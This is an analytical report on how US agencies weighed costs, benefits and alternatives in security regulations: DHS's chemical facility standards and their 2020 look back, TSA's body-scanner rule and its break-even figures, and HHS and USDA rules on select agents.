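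Opponents told DHS that the idea came from environmental policy and had no place in a security rule. Their claim has some historical support, since the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* describes plant security as an environmental issue that became linked to terrorism only after 2001. One association made a stronger argument, that a mandate could shift risk instead of reducing it and could limit the production of some chemicals. For instance, a plant that keeps a smaller stock may need more frequent deliveries through the surrounding towns. This is another form of the displacement problem, and its importance would vary by plant.

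DHS did not weigh these arguments. Section 550 forbids the Secretary to reject a plan "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure", and DHS answered that such measures include safer technologies. It had already concluded in the draft that it could not get around the ban by writing standards that left a plant only one way to comply. This reasoning rules out a mandate to use safer technologies. It less clearly rules out the milder request that plants study them, because a study requirement leaves the choice with the plant, and a missing study is arguably not a missing security measure. DHS did not discuss this distinction.

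Even when the law rules out a better option, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells agencies to identify the legal constraint and estimate what it costs. Congress could have used such an estimate, since Section 550 was due to expire in three years and members were already discussing a fuller law. DHS said it had no figures because it could not predict how many plants would stop making a chemical or switch to a weaker form. It thought some plants might find this cheapest, but that such changes depend on the individual plant and can take years of design, testing and new permits. It therefore based its cost estimates on fences, lighting and guards.

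The rule still gave owners a reason to consider safer chemicals. A site that cut its holdings could ask DHS to screen it again and, if its risk had fallen far enough, leave the program and avoid its costs. DHS said in 2007 that the rule would override state measures that conflicted with or frustrated it. In the appropriations act for fiscal 2008, Congress allowed states to set stricter security rules unless there was "an actual conflict" with Section 550.

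### How DHS estimated the cost

DHS had little information on which sites the rule would cover or what they would buy to comply, so it copied a method the Coast Guard had used for port facilities in 2003. Analysts estimated costs for a few hypothetical plants meant to be typical, then multiplied to get a total for the thousands of real ones.

Analysts first separated sites where the concern was a release of chemicals from sites where it was theft. They divided release sites into three groups: open sites with at least 100 employees, which they assumed had five entrances to guard; open sites with fewer employees, with two; and enclosed buildings, with one. Theft sites formed the fourth group. Each group had four tiers, which made 16 model facilities.

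For each model, DHS's own specialists estimated what the likely measures would cost and what percentage of sites would adopt them. DHS expected between 1,500 and 6,500 sites, with a "best guess" of 5,000. With 5,000 sites, the cost came to $3.6 billion through 2009, when the legal authority would run out, and $8.5 billion over ten years, both at a 7 percent discount rate. Equipment made up 59 percent of the three-year spending before discounting, site security officers 19 percent and guards 11 percent.

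The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that later ran the program, set out the underlying figures in its *Retrospective Analysis of the 2007 Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020):

| Sites covered | Cost through 2009 (7 percent discount rate) |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | $1.16 billion |
| 5,000 | $3.56 billion |
| 6,500 | $4.60 billion |

This range partly reflected a decision, although DHS presented it as uncertainty about a fact. Section 550 let the Secretary decide which sites were high risk, and DHS maintained that no court could review that decision. A narrower program was therefore a real option, and the assessment already contained its cost. Tiers 1 and 2 accounted for about $1.55 billion of the $3.56 billion. With the cost of screening everyone, a program limited to those two tiers would have cost roughly $1.7 billion, and extending it to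 Tiers 3 and 4 added $1.9 billion. OMB asks agencies to compare options incrementally, which here would mean judging whether the extension improved safety enough to justify the additional $1.9 billion.

There is no sign that DHS compared alternative rules. The preamble to the rule describes none. Two weeks after publication, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, sent lawmakers its review, *Department of Homeland Security* (2007). The review says DHS followed the required procedures, and it describes the costs and benefits of only the one rule. CISA's much longer 2020 summary lists the three site counts and nothing else that varied, though it also says the assessment complied with the executive order on comparing alternatives. If the full assessment in the rule's docket did compare other rules, the comparison was too slight to appear in any of these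 accounts.

In the draft, DHS also asked the public how many tiers to create, what should separate them and how often to inspect the facilities in each. These were real regulatory alternatives, and the department chose among them based on public comments and its own judgment, without publishing what each would cost.

### Benefits in words

DHS did not quantify the rule's benefits. When a commenter observed that doing so would require assumptions about the threat, DHS agreed that quantifying them was difficult and referred to its qualitative description.

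DHS first described the usual market failure, an externality, and added that a firm that spent more on security would be at a disadvantage to competitors that did not. Holding every firm in a tier to the same standard would remove that disadvantage. DHS then argued that the threat was credible. It cited the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which reportedly killed about 3,800 people, and a Justice Department finding that the risk of terrorists causing a release was "both real and credible". It also cited testimony that an attack on a large tank of toxic gas near a city could kill as many people as a crude nuclear device, and a report that US chemical trade publications had been found in a cave used by Osama bin Laden.

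This evidence supports doing something about chemical plants, but it is little help in choosing between this rule and a stricter or looser one, because Bhopal was an accident and the trade publications don't indicate how often anyone would attack. The rest of the section explains how each standard would help. For example, a secure perimeter deters intruders, and drills make staff quicker to respond. These explanations are plausible, but they would be the same if DHS had covered 1,500 sites or 6,500, or asked for twice as many guards.

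### The 2020 look back

By 2020 CISA had ten years of filings to check the 2007 cost estimate against. In 2017 dollars and at a 7 percent discount rate, the 2007 estimate for ten years was $9.84 billion, and CISA's new estimate was $1.68 billion, 83 percent lower.

| Ten-year cost ($ million, 2017 dollars) | 2007 estimate | 2020 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures | 6,126 | 112 |
| Site security officers | 2,322 | 953 |
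| Training, drills, background checks and similar | 977 | 458 |
| Questionnaires, assessments and plans | 401 | 115 |
| Other | 12 | 45 |
| Total | 9,838 | 1,682 |

Part of the error was the number of sites. DHS covered 3,216 rather than the expected 5,000. (CISA calls this an overestimate of 36 percent, but 5,000 is 55 percent more than 3,216.) DHS also got the mix of sites wrong. It had assumed that 62 percent would fall under the rule because of a possible release, which is expensive to guard against, but the true share was 24 percent, or about 770 sites instead of 3,100. Most of the program turned out to be about theft, though the case for the rule had relied heavily on the danger of toxic gas clouds.

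A larger part was the cost of security measures. CISA reviewed 1,418 approved plans and counted the measures that owners listed as planned, meaning not yet in place. Averaged over all covered sites, new measures cost about $35,000 per site over ten years, compared with $1.2 million in the 2007 estimate. CISA offers two explanations. Performance standards let owners find cheaper methods than DHS had expected, which is the advantage OMB claims for such standards. Many sites also already had fences and alarms, whose cost belonged in the baseline.

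Under the second explanation, measures that belong in the baseline should be excluded from the rule's benefits as well as its costs. CISA revised only the costs and did not correct the benefits that DHS described in 2007, many of which came from perimeters and access control. CISA also concedes that it cannot tell whether owners installed these measures as ordinary business practice or because they expected the rule. If they expected it, both the costs and the benefits should be attributed to the rule.

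The blog Chemical Facility Security News, which praised CISA's effort, made a similar objection in a comment on the look back. CISA had assumed that any security measure a plan listed as current was in place before the rule, but many sites improved their security during the long wait for approval. The comment also noted that CISA included no costs for cybersecurity or emergency response, both of which the standards required, or for sites that paid to reduce their risk and leave the program. CISA's estimate is therefore probably too low. But the missing costs would have to average about $2.5 million per covered site to bring the total up to the 2007 figure, which is hard to believe for firewalls and emergency plans. The 2007 estimate was too high, though it is uncertain by how much.

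Neither estimate includes government spending. DHS spent $595 million on the program in its early years, equal to about a third of CISA's estimate of the total cost to industry, before any adjustment for inflation or discounting.

These errors would have mattered if DHS had compared wider and narrower programs in 2007. It expected a Tier 1 site to cost $7.0 million over ten years, almost twelve times the $0.6 million for a Tier 4 site. In the look back, the ratio is a little over three, and a Tier 4 site costs slightly more than a Tier 3 site. The 2007 estimates therefore made the lowest-risk sites look like a cheap addition to the program, although each cost about as much as a Tier 3 site and posed less risk.

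### Renewal, lapse and what followed

Some sites were in the wrong tier. In early 2010 DHS officials learned that a computational error in the model that ranked the sites had led them to overestimate the risk at about 250. Since a higher tier meant tougher standards, such an error can cost an owner money without improving safety. Outsiders had little chance of catching it because DHS kept its method for assigning tiers from the public.

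Congress kept the program going anyway by repeatedly extending its three-year authority. Shea (2014) noted that July, in *Statutory Authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, that the authority was due to end in October. In December 2014 Congress renewed it for four years and, among other changes, gave sites in Tiers 3 and 4 the option of adopting a list of specific measures from DHS and skipping the inspection that normally came before approval. This option was close to a design standard, but sites could still choose the performance standards instead. Some owners, especially small ones without security staff, may prefer to be told what to buy, a possibility that the published accounts of the 2007 analysis do not consider. Congress extended the program again in 2019.

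In 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the program for two more years. The chemical industry also supported renewal, and companies particularly valued the program's checks of employees and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which no private firm can run itself. One senator's objection can stop a bill from passing without a full debate, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected shortly before the summer recess. The program's authority lapsed in July. Axios reported in August that Congress would probably restore it in September.

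Paul argued, as quoted by Axios, that "every company has a self-incentive to protect hazardous chemicals", and he wanted an amendment against duplicate federal programs. DHS had answered the first point in 2007, when it explained that owners have an incentive to prevent only the losses they would bear themselves. The look back shows that many plants had secured themselves without waiting for an inspector, though perhaps because they expected one. Supporters had no estimate of how much risk the program removed beyond what companies would have removed on their own, because neither DHS in 2007 nor CISA in 2020 had produced one.

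Three years later, GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) reported that DHS had discontinued the program and that high-risk sites were now responsible for finding and reducing their own risks. CISA's staff for the chemical sector had fallen from 214 to 52 between fiscal 2024 and 2025, and the agency had cut or ended services such as most on-site assessments. By DHS's count, more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a site that uses high-risk chemicals.

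CISA officials and the companies GAO interviewed agreed that the watchlist check was the worst loss and that its absence posed substantial risks. These are the judgments of people who ran or used the program, drawn from interviews and visits to five sites, not measurements of how security has changed since 2023. They suggest that the check was the part of the program companies could least replace. The 2007 cost estimate included $8 million for appeals against watchlist matches, out of $4.5 billion over three years, and the description of benefits covered background checks in a few sentences. GAO recommended that CISA offer the check again as a voluntary service, asking Congress for authority if necessary. In May 2026 CISA said it was exploring whether its existing powers were enough to do so, but DHS did not accept the recommendation.

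## How did TSA compare body scanners with other ways of screening passengers?

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that runs airport checkpoints, had more room to choose than the drafters of the chemical plant rule. Congress had told it to give high priority to equipment that detects non-metallic weapons and explosives, but had not specified which equipment to use or which passengers to screen with it. TSA began installing body scanners in 2008. It published an analysis of the alternatives in 2013, after a court ordered it to take public comment, and added break-even figures for two of its five options in 2016.

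### Installed first, analyzed later

Walk-through metal detectors cannot find plastic explosives. On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over the United States with a non-metallic bomb hidden in his underwear. TSA's body scanners bounce radio waves off passengers to reveal both metallic and non-metallic objects under their clothing, and an officer then usually pats down the spot the machine flags. TSA (2016) put the cost of the scanner program at $41 million in 2009 and $339 million in 2011.

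The early scanners produced an image of the naked body, which an officer in another room checked. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked TSA to take public comment. TSA replied in May 2010 that it did not regard the letter as a petition for a rule (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*). EPIC then went to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. On July 15, 2011, Judge Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous court, found no justification for TSA's failure to propose a rule and take comments (*Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al*). He reasoned that few procedures bear "directly and significantly upon so many members of the public" (quoted in EPIC, 2011). The court did not find the scans unconstitutional, and it let TSA keep using the machines but told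 it to act "promptly" (Rusch, *D.C. Circuit Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for TSA Rule*).

TSA took more than four and a half years to issue the final rule. It published a proposal on March 26, 2013. In 2015 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, sued with others over the delay, and that October the court ordered TSA to produce a schedule for finishing the rule, according to the group's *CEI v. TSA*. The final rule came out on March 3, 2016, when TSA had 793 scanners at about 157 airports. By the end of 2014, the program had already cost two-thirds of the $2.1 billion that TSA expected for 2008 to 2017.

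### Four options in the proposal

TSA's 2013 analysis had four options:

- keep metal detectors alone, as before 2008;
- add pat-downs for a large random share of passengers;
- add explosives trace tests for a random share, in which an officer swabs a person or object and a machine checks the swab for explosive residue;
- use body scanners as a main screening method.

TSA measured all of them against the checkpoint as it was before 2008, so it did not hide the scanners' cost in the baseline.

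TSA estimated full costs only for scanners. For pat-downs and trace tests, it described the extra staff and longer waits without giving a total cost. It compared effectiveness qualitatively: metal detectors miss non-metallic bombs, trace tests miss non-explosive weapons, and pat-downs work but are slow and intrusive. TSA also had a risk-reduction analysis, but it classified the results and told the public only that the chance of a successful attack "generally decreases" as it deploys scanners.

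The public evidence was mostly a list of things officers had found with the scanners, such as a plastic dagger hidden in a comb and a packet of powder the size of a thumbprint. These finds show that a scanner can reveal small non-metallic objects, but not how often it misses them or how often a swab or a pat-down would have found a bomb.

The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, gave the proposal 11 points out of 30 in its *Regulatory Report Card* (2013), with 2 out of 5 for its treatment of alternatives. TSA got full marks for listing other options, but 1 out of 5 for showing how they would change the benefits and 0 for identifying the option with the highest net benefit. The economists who reviewed the proposal thought the analysis read "like an attempt to justify the prior decision". They said scanners might still be the best choice, but nobody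 could tell from the analysis.

They also noted that TSA had considered only options that set procedures for every checkpoint to follow. It could have considered a performance standard, under which each airport would choose its own screening program and have to pass random, unannounced tests by TSA. Measuring results is usually the hard part of a performance standard for security, but testers carrying fake bombs could have measured at least part of them. TSA's final analysis didn't include a performance standard either.

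### The critics' break-even and TSA's answers

In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment for the Mercatus Center, Nesbit (2013) suggested that if TSA had to keep its estimate of reduced risk secret, it could publish a break-even analysis for scanners and each alternative.

In a comment titled *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) argued that TSA could test the scanners' cost-effectiveness without revealing any secret, by assuming that they work. Jim Harper worked on privacy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, and his co-authors had written the air marshal study. The real detection rate would matter only if the scanners passed that test, and the analysis might then have to draw on classified data. The comment also mocked the claim that risk "generally decreases", since adding one bomb-sniffing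 dog at one airport would meet the same standard.

They estimated that a bomber had a 90 percent chance of getting past the metal detector and the officers, a 50 percent chance of getting past the crew and passengers, a 75 percent chance of setting off the bomb, and a 75 percent chance that the blast would bring down the plane. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of success. They assumed that a scanner would stop 85 to 90 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, which lowers the chance to about 3 percent. Using a cost of $1.2 billion a year and a loss of $25 billion per attack, they concluded that scanners are worth their cost only if there would otherwise be a successful attack about every five years.

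That conclusion has the same labeling error as the air marshal figure. A scanner cuts a bomber's chance of success by 22 percentage points, so 0.22 bombers a year would have to reach the checkpoint for the program to break even ($1.2 billion divided by 22 percent of $25 billion). Only a quarter of them would have succeeded without the scanner, so on the paper's own assumptions the break-even rate is one otherwise successful attack about every 18 years.

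The more accurate label weakens their case but does not defeat it. Harper and colleagues counted four people worldwide who boarded aircraft with bombs hidden on their bodies in the nine years after September 11, and none of them boarded in the United States. If bombers had been reaching American checkpoints at a rate of 0.22 a year, the chance of seeing none in those nine years would have been a little more than one in ten.

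They also argued that unpleasant screening makes people drive instead of fly, which is more dangerous, and cited research that attributed about 500 extra road deaths a year to airport security measures introduced after 2001. TSA replied that the study came out in 2007, before the scanners, and covered much larger changes such as the federal takeover of screening. It said it had seen no credible evidence that scanners reduce demand for flights. TSA was right that the 500 deaths were not evidence about scanners, but far fewer deaths would still matter. At the $9.1 million per death TSA used, about 22 extra road deaths a year would equal the annual cost in its final analysis. TSA did not estimate how many road deaths scanners might cause, though it cited another study of extra driving deaths after September 11 as evidence of the harm a successful attack can cause.

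TSA did not change its position on secrecy. It said information about screening procedures was sensitive, so policy decisions based on it had to stay classified, and pointed to its new break-even analysis. It could not put a dollar value on lost privacy and said no commenter had offered a method. Some commenters thought the lack of successful attacks showed that scanners were unnecessary. TSA answered that this lack "lends support to the opposite conclusion", because the scanners might be deterring attackers. But no attack from a US airport had succeeded between September 11 and the introduction of the scanners either, so the lack of attacks is consistent with both views.

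### The 2016 cost and break-even figures

In its final impact analysis, TSA cut its estimate of the annualized cost (the yearly average, adjusted for discounting) by 31 percent, from $295.56 million to $204.57 million. The higher figure is corrected for an error TSA made in annualizing the proposal's costs. The analysis is in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Joint Appendix* (2016), a collection of documents from the later court case.

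| Annualized cost ($ million, 7 percent discount rate) | 2013 proposal | 2016 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 216.40 | 117.17 |
| Equipment | 70.62 | 56.53 |
| Training | 5.81 | 27.68 |
| Time of passengers who decline a scan | 2.08 | 2.60 |
| Other | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Total | 295.56 | 204.57 |

Most of the drop came from personnel costs, because TSA had replaced its earlier staffing estimate with one based on the hours the machines actually ran. It also lengthened the assumed life of a scanner from eight years to ten and lowered the number of machines from 821 to 793. Nesbit had argued that TSA was understating costs by ignoring wage growth, which would have added about $33 million over four years, but the staffing revision lowered the estimate by much more than that.

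TSA calculated break-even figures for five types of aircraft, assuming that a bomb kills everyone on board. It added the price of the plane and about $0.9 million for the emergency response to the value of the lives lost, then divided the total by the annualized cost of scanners to find how often they must prevent such an attack. It did the same for pat-downs, which it estimated would cost $497.03 million a year.

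| Aircraft | People on board | Loss per attack ($ million) | Scanners must prevent one attack every | Pat-downs must prevent one attack every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-700 | 110 | 1,075 | 5.25 years | 2.16 years |
| Airbus A320 | 133 | 1,305 | 6.38 years | 2.63 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | 148 | 1,434 | 7.01 years | 2.89 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | 274 | 2,791 | 13.64 years | 5.61 years |
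| Airbus A380 | 479 | 4,811 | 23.52 years | 9.68 years |

TSA's figures are consistent with each other. Multiplying $204.57 million by 5.25 and by 23.52 gives the smallest and largest losses, about $1.1 billion and $4.8 billion. Recalculating each loss from TSA's rounded numbers for seats, average occupancy and aircraft price gives a result within 1 percent of TSA's total.

The range of 5.25 to 23.5 years still makes the scanners look better than it should. TSA described the scenario as a bomb on a domestic flight, but it also wrote that the two largest planes typically fly international routes. The three smaller planes were among the five most used in its 2014 domestic data, and for those the scanners must prevent an attack every five to seven years. The annualized cost is also an average that includes 2008 and 2009, when TSA had few machines. The annualized cost for 2015 to 2017 was $235.56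 million, which lowers the range to between 4.6 and 20 years.

TSA left out a much larger item on the other side. It counted only the plane, the people on board and the emergency response, and said that it was therefore understating the benefits of preventing an attack. Harper and colleagues, who opposed the scanners, had assumed a loss of $25 billion because they included harm to the economy and to air travel. The disagreement looks different when each side's cost is set against each side's loss:

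| Scanners must prevent one attack every | Loss of $1.1 billion (TSA, Boeing 737-700) | Loss of $4.8 billion (TSA, Airbus A380) | Loss of $25 billion (Harper and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of $205 million a year (TSA) | 5.25 years | 23.5 years | 122 years |
| Cost of $1.2 billion a year (Harper and colleagues) | 11 months | 4 years | 21 years |

With the critics' estimate of the loss from an attack and TSA's estimate of the program's cost, scanners would need to prevent only one attack in 122 years. The critics' higher cost covered 1,800 machines, enough for far more lanes, which they thought necessary because an attacker could visit airports to find a lane without a scanner. TSA replied that it put its machines where the risk was highest. If the critics were right about attackers, TSA's cheaper program would also prevent fewer attacks, so preventing one in 122 years would be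 harder than it looks.

TSA could therefore have made the rule looser or stricter by changing the number of scanners. Circular A-4 asks agencies to consider options on either side of the one they prefer, but TSA did not compare 400 scanners with 793 or 1,800.

### The other options in 2016

The final analysis had five options because TSA added random scans of passengers who had already passed through a metal detector. The preamble to the rule still mentions "three other options", although its table lists four besides the chosen one. Of these alternatives, TSA analyzed only pat-downs in the same way as scanners.

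| Option | Ten-year cost, undiscounted | Break-even figure | TSA's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors only | None (the baseline) | No | Misses non-metallic bombs |
| Metal detectors and pat-downs | $5.5 billion | Yes | Slow, intrusive and labor-intensive |
| Metal detectors and trace tests | Not estimated | No | Misses weapons and bomb parts that are not explosive |
| Metal detectors and random scans | Not estimated | No | Leaves most passengers unscanned |
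| Scanners as a main method | $2.1 billion | Yes | Chosen |

For pat-downs, TSA assumed that officers would search 80 percent of the passengers who would otherwise go through a scanner, the minimum it considered acceptable for security. Each search would take 80 seconds, or about a dollar's worth of the passenger's time, and TSA would need 6,246 more full-time staff than with scanners. TSA described the resulting $5.5 billion as the additional cost compared with scanners, but its method measures that amount against the metal-detector baseline. Pat-downs would cost $3.4 billion more than scanners.

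The break-even figure for pat-downs added little to this. TSA said in the analysis that pat-downs offer "similar levels of screening" to scanners, and if so the cheaper method wins without any estimate of the threat. (In the preamble it said the opposite, that random pat-downs would not match scanners because some passengers would skip them.)

Trace tests were the most important alternative, because many commenters preferred them and they might have been cheaper. TSA declined to do a break-even analysis of them because it did not consider them a "viable" substitute, but it had most of what it needed for a rough cost estimate. A swab takes 20 to 30 seconds, compared with 80 for a pat-down. If staff and passenger time rise in proportion to the length of the check, testing the same 80 percent of passengers would cost 25/80 of the pat-down total, or about $1.7 billion over ten years. That is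 $0.4 billion less than the scanners, or 26 cents for each of nearly 1.6 billion tests, but it leaves out swabs, gloves and machines. With those included, the two options could easily have cost about the same. TSA would then have had to decide whether scanners stop more bombs, and its published evidence was thinnest on that question.

TSA ruled out random scans because they would leave most passengers unscanned. But it could choose what share of passengers to scan, and it had set the share at 80 percent for pat-downs. Randomly scanning 80 percent would have avoided this problem, though it would have looked much like the rule TSA chose.

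### The second court case

The Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group, challenged the final rule on May 2, 2016, and the court joined their case with one from EPIC. The Competitive Enterprise Institute focused on travelers who would drive instead of fly.

EPIC concentrated on trace tests. In EPIC's *Final Reply Brief*, filed in December 2016, its lawyers cited a 2008 decision in which the same court had held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it neglects reasonable alternatives or rejects them without a reasoned explanation. They argued that TSA had done this to the combination of metal detectors and random swabs:

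- TSA's lawyers had answered a different proposal, to swab passengers as the main screening method, which nobody had made.
- TSA called non-metallic explosives the greatest threat, so a test designed to find explosives should not fail because it misses a ceramic knife.
- TSA said swabs would slow the lines and cost more, but had estimated neither effect.
- TSA had spent five pages on the costs and break-even point of pat-downs, which it considered expensive, and had done no such analysis for swabs.

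The last two points are hard to answer from the published analysis. The argument about ceramic knives is weaker, because TSA was also worried about plastic and ceramic bomb parts, which a swab might miss. EPIC also cited a 2014 study in which researchers got simulated explosives past a Rapiscan X-ray body scanner by molding them to the body. TSA had removed that type of scanner from its checkpoints by the time of the final rule, so the study is weak evidence about the scanners then in use.

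The D.C. Circuit ruled for TSA on May 26, 2017, according to Law360's *Competitive Enterprise Inst., et al v. DHS, et al* (2017). In a short memorandum, *Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al., v. DHS* (2017), the judges wrote that no argument had enough merit "to justify a published opinion". They summarized the challenge on alternatives as a claim that TSA had not provided evidence that scanners were the best method. They held that TSA had responded adequately in the final rule, which gave reasons for rejecting each of the main alternatives, and they deferred to its judgment "on such an issue of national security".

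The D.C. Circuit did not mention the impact analysis, the trace tests or the missing break-even figure. It accepted TSA's written reasons without numbers to support them. The same court had ruled against TSA in 2011 for adopting the scanners without first seeking public comment, but the judges could decide that question without weighing any threat.

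## What did the select agent analyses compare?

TSA estimated the cost of two of its five options. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) estimated the cost of only one version of its rules on dangerous pathogens in the summaries it published in 2002 and 2005. Its main choice was which pathogens to regulate, and it made that choice on medical and scientific grounds, without estimating what listing each pathogen would cost the laboratories that studied it.

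### How the rules grew

A select agent is a microbe or toxin that the government has listed because it could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. *Regulation of Select Agents and Toxins in the U.S.* (Bane 2015), a slide presentation by a policy official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), traces regulation of these agents to the Antiterrorism Act of 1996. The resulting rules took effect in April 1997 and applied only to facilities that sent or received listed agents, so a laboratory that stored anthrax without transferring it was not covered.

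In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. Congress responded with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which extended federal control to the possession and use of select agents. HHS, acting through CDC, issued an interim final rule in December 2002 and a final rule in March 2005. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, issued matching rules for agents that threaten livestock and crops. Both departments regulate agents that threaten both people and animals, such as anthrax.

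Under these rules, an institution that holds a listed agent must register, write security and emergency plans, keep an inventory, accept inspections and report any theft, loss or release. Everyone with access to the agent must pass a federal background check. In October 2012 the two departments put the most dangerous agents in a top tier, Tier 1, with stricter requirements.

### What Congress had already decided

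HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) shows how much the Act had already decided. Congress required an interim final rule and set its effective date. It also exempted diagnostic laboratories that transfer or destroy the agents and toxins they identify, capped fines at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, and protected registration and security records from public requests for disclosure.

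Congress also required the background checks and specified who could not pass them. A "restricted person" includes anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, anyone who uses illegal drugs, and nationals of countries that sponsor terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. APHIS (2005) therefore turned down most of the alternatives that commenters suggested for the checks. One commenter wanted the government to accept the security clearances that Energy Department laboratories already issue, and APHIS replied that the Act had no exemption for them. Another wanted APHIS to be able to approve an exceptionally talented scientist who was technically barred but posed no danger, and APHIS replied that the statutory requirements were clear.

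According to APHIS, the Act said the agency "must" keep restricted persons away from agents that threaten both people and animals, but "may" do so for agents that threaten only animals or plants. A waiver therefore looks like a real option for agents that threaten only animals or plants, but APHIS did not discuss its benefits or costs.

The departments still had to decide which agents to list, how much of a toxin a researcher could hold before the rules applied, and what physical security and record-keeping to require.

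### One rule, two cost estimates

HHS estimated the cost of its rule before the rule took effect, and again in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), using what institutions had spent.

| | 2002 estimate | 2005 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions registered | 817 | 350 |
| Staff needing a background check | about 20,000 | 8,394 |
| First-year cost | $106 million | $36 million |
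| Cost in each later year | $30 million | $14 million |
| Annualized cost over 20 years | $41 million | $16 million |

The annualized cost per institution fell only slightly, from about $50,000 to about $46,000. HHS had mainly overestimated how many institutions would register. It had asked broadly about who held listed agents, and so had counted, among others, people who used Botox, which is made from a listed toxin.

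In 2005 HHS concluded that the rule was not economically significant because its costs would not exceed $100 million in any single year. By that test the interim rule was significant when HHS issued it, because its estimated first-year cost was $106 million, and the executive order would have required a full analysis of feasible alternatives. In 2002 HHS published the annualized total of $41 million and a range of costs for individual institutions, but did not mention the $106 million.

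HHS used existing practice as its baseline. It contacted some institutions and found that most already followed a safety manual from CDC and the National Institutes of Health. It assumed that only 52 of the 817 had inadequate safety practices, and estimated that 85 percent already tracked their stocks of listed agents. This baseline kept the cost estimate low, but it should also have limited the benefits, as with the fences that chemical plants had already built. HHS came close to conceding this when it described the requirements as largely common sense that institutions should already be following.

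About a dozen commenters, nearly all of them universities or related organizations, responded to the analysis, and about eight said HHS's cost estimates were too low. HHS disputed their figures. One commenter reported a first-year cost of $4 million, but it was a state system with ten schools, and HHS pointed out that dividing the sum among five or six of them gave roughly its own estimate. Another university expected to spend more than $1 million, about 40 percent above HHS's estimate for its model facility. HHS said it could not tell whether that laboratory was unusual, and left its analysis unchanged.

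### The break-even figure HHS did not calculate

HHS called the benefits "clear, although difficult to quantify". It illustrated them with the costs of the 2001 letters: more than $23 million to decontaminate one Senate office building, about $2 billion in lost postal revenue, and up to $3 billion for cleaning postal buildings and buying equipment to sanitize mail. It did not compare these costs, which total about $5 billion before counting deaths, illness or lost work elsewhere in the economy, with the cost of the rule. At $16 million a year, the rule would break even if it prevented one such attack every 314 years. At the 2002 estimate of $41 million, it would need to prevent one every 122 years.

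These figures support the rule strongly, and more than TSA's figures supported the body scanners. They overstate the case a little, because some of the lost postal revenue presumably went to other carriers and was not a loss to the country. If the rule stopped only one attack in ten, an attack on the scale of 2001 would have to occur about every 31 years for the rule to break even.

The 2001 anthrax letters are a reason to doubt that the rule would stop many attacks. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was an Army laboratory scientist whose job involved working with anthrax. Registration and a check for criminal convictions offer little protection against such a trusted employee. One commenter on the 2002 rule argued that inventories could also fail to reveal a theft, because a thief is more likely to take a trace of material and grow a new culture from it than to take a vial, and the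 count would still be right. HHS answered that ignoring missing agents would slow its response, which is true but does not help when a theft leaves nothing missing.

### Tier 1 and the joint analysis of 2012

President Obama ordered the tiers in Executive Order 13546 of July 2010. According to CDC (2012), he told HHS to designate the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the greatest potential for mass casualties or economic damage, explore options for graded protection of those agents, and consider shortening the whole list. The order also created a panel of federal security experts to advise on which agents to choose and how to protect them. CDC asked the public whether to tier the list in its proposal of October 2011, fifteen months after the president had ordered the tiers.

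The final HHS rule put eleven agents in Tier 1, including the Ebola, Marburg and smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax, and botulinum toxin. The Department of Agriculture added the viruses that cause foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, a cattle disease. An institution that holds any of these agents must meet specific physical security standards, assess each person's suitability before granting access, and keep monitoring them afterwards. The last two measures fit the FBI's account of the 2001 letters much better than the original checks did.

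The departments wrote one impact analysis for both rules. Their baseline was again existing practice, now including the 2005 rules, and they noted that many institutions already took some or all of the new measures. When they proposed the rules, they had no ready information on what individual sites would have to change or at what cost, so they offered general observations about costs. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2012) refers readers to the same observations a year later. The executive summaries of the two final rules give no total cost. They describe the benefit as a lower likelihood of an accidental or deliberate release and do not repeat the anthrax costs HHS had used before.

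An analysis of the tiers could have compared at least three designs: keeping all agents under one standard, adding requirements only for the top tier (Tier 1), or adding them for Tier 1 and relaxing them for the other agents. The departments chose the second and also dropped some agents from the list. Their summaries describe no lighter regime for agents that stayed on the list outside Tier 1. In their proposal, the departments did ask whether security within Tier 1 should vary with the type of use. A laboratory that stores a sealed vial poses different risks from one that grows the microbe by the liter.

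The departments gave institutions some choice over how to comply. When one commenter feared that the new rules would raise costs unsustainably, APHIS answered that it had kept the requirements general so that each institution could meet them in the way "most cost-effective" for it, and that its guidance offered examples, not mandatory procedures. It also used two outside documents that commenters had recommended for the guidance. HHS had been less flexible in 2005, when commenters asked for performance standards on record-keeping and it replied that specific requirements applied fairly to everyone. But after biologists said it was impossible to keep an exact count of organisms that multiply, HHS limited the inventory to agents in long-term storage.

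### Which agents to list

Adding or removing an agent determines whether dozens of laboratories fall under the rules, so the list was the main way to make the program stricter or looser. The 2002 Act required HHS to consider an agent's effect on health, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. Congress also allowed "any other criteria" the Secretary thought appropriate, so HHS could have considered the burden on research, but its published reasons for listing agents concern the agents themselves.

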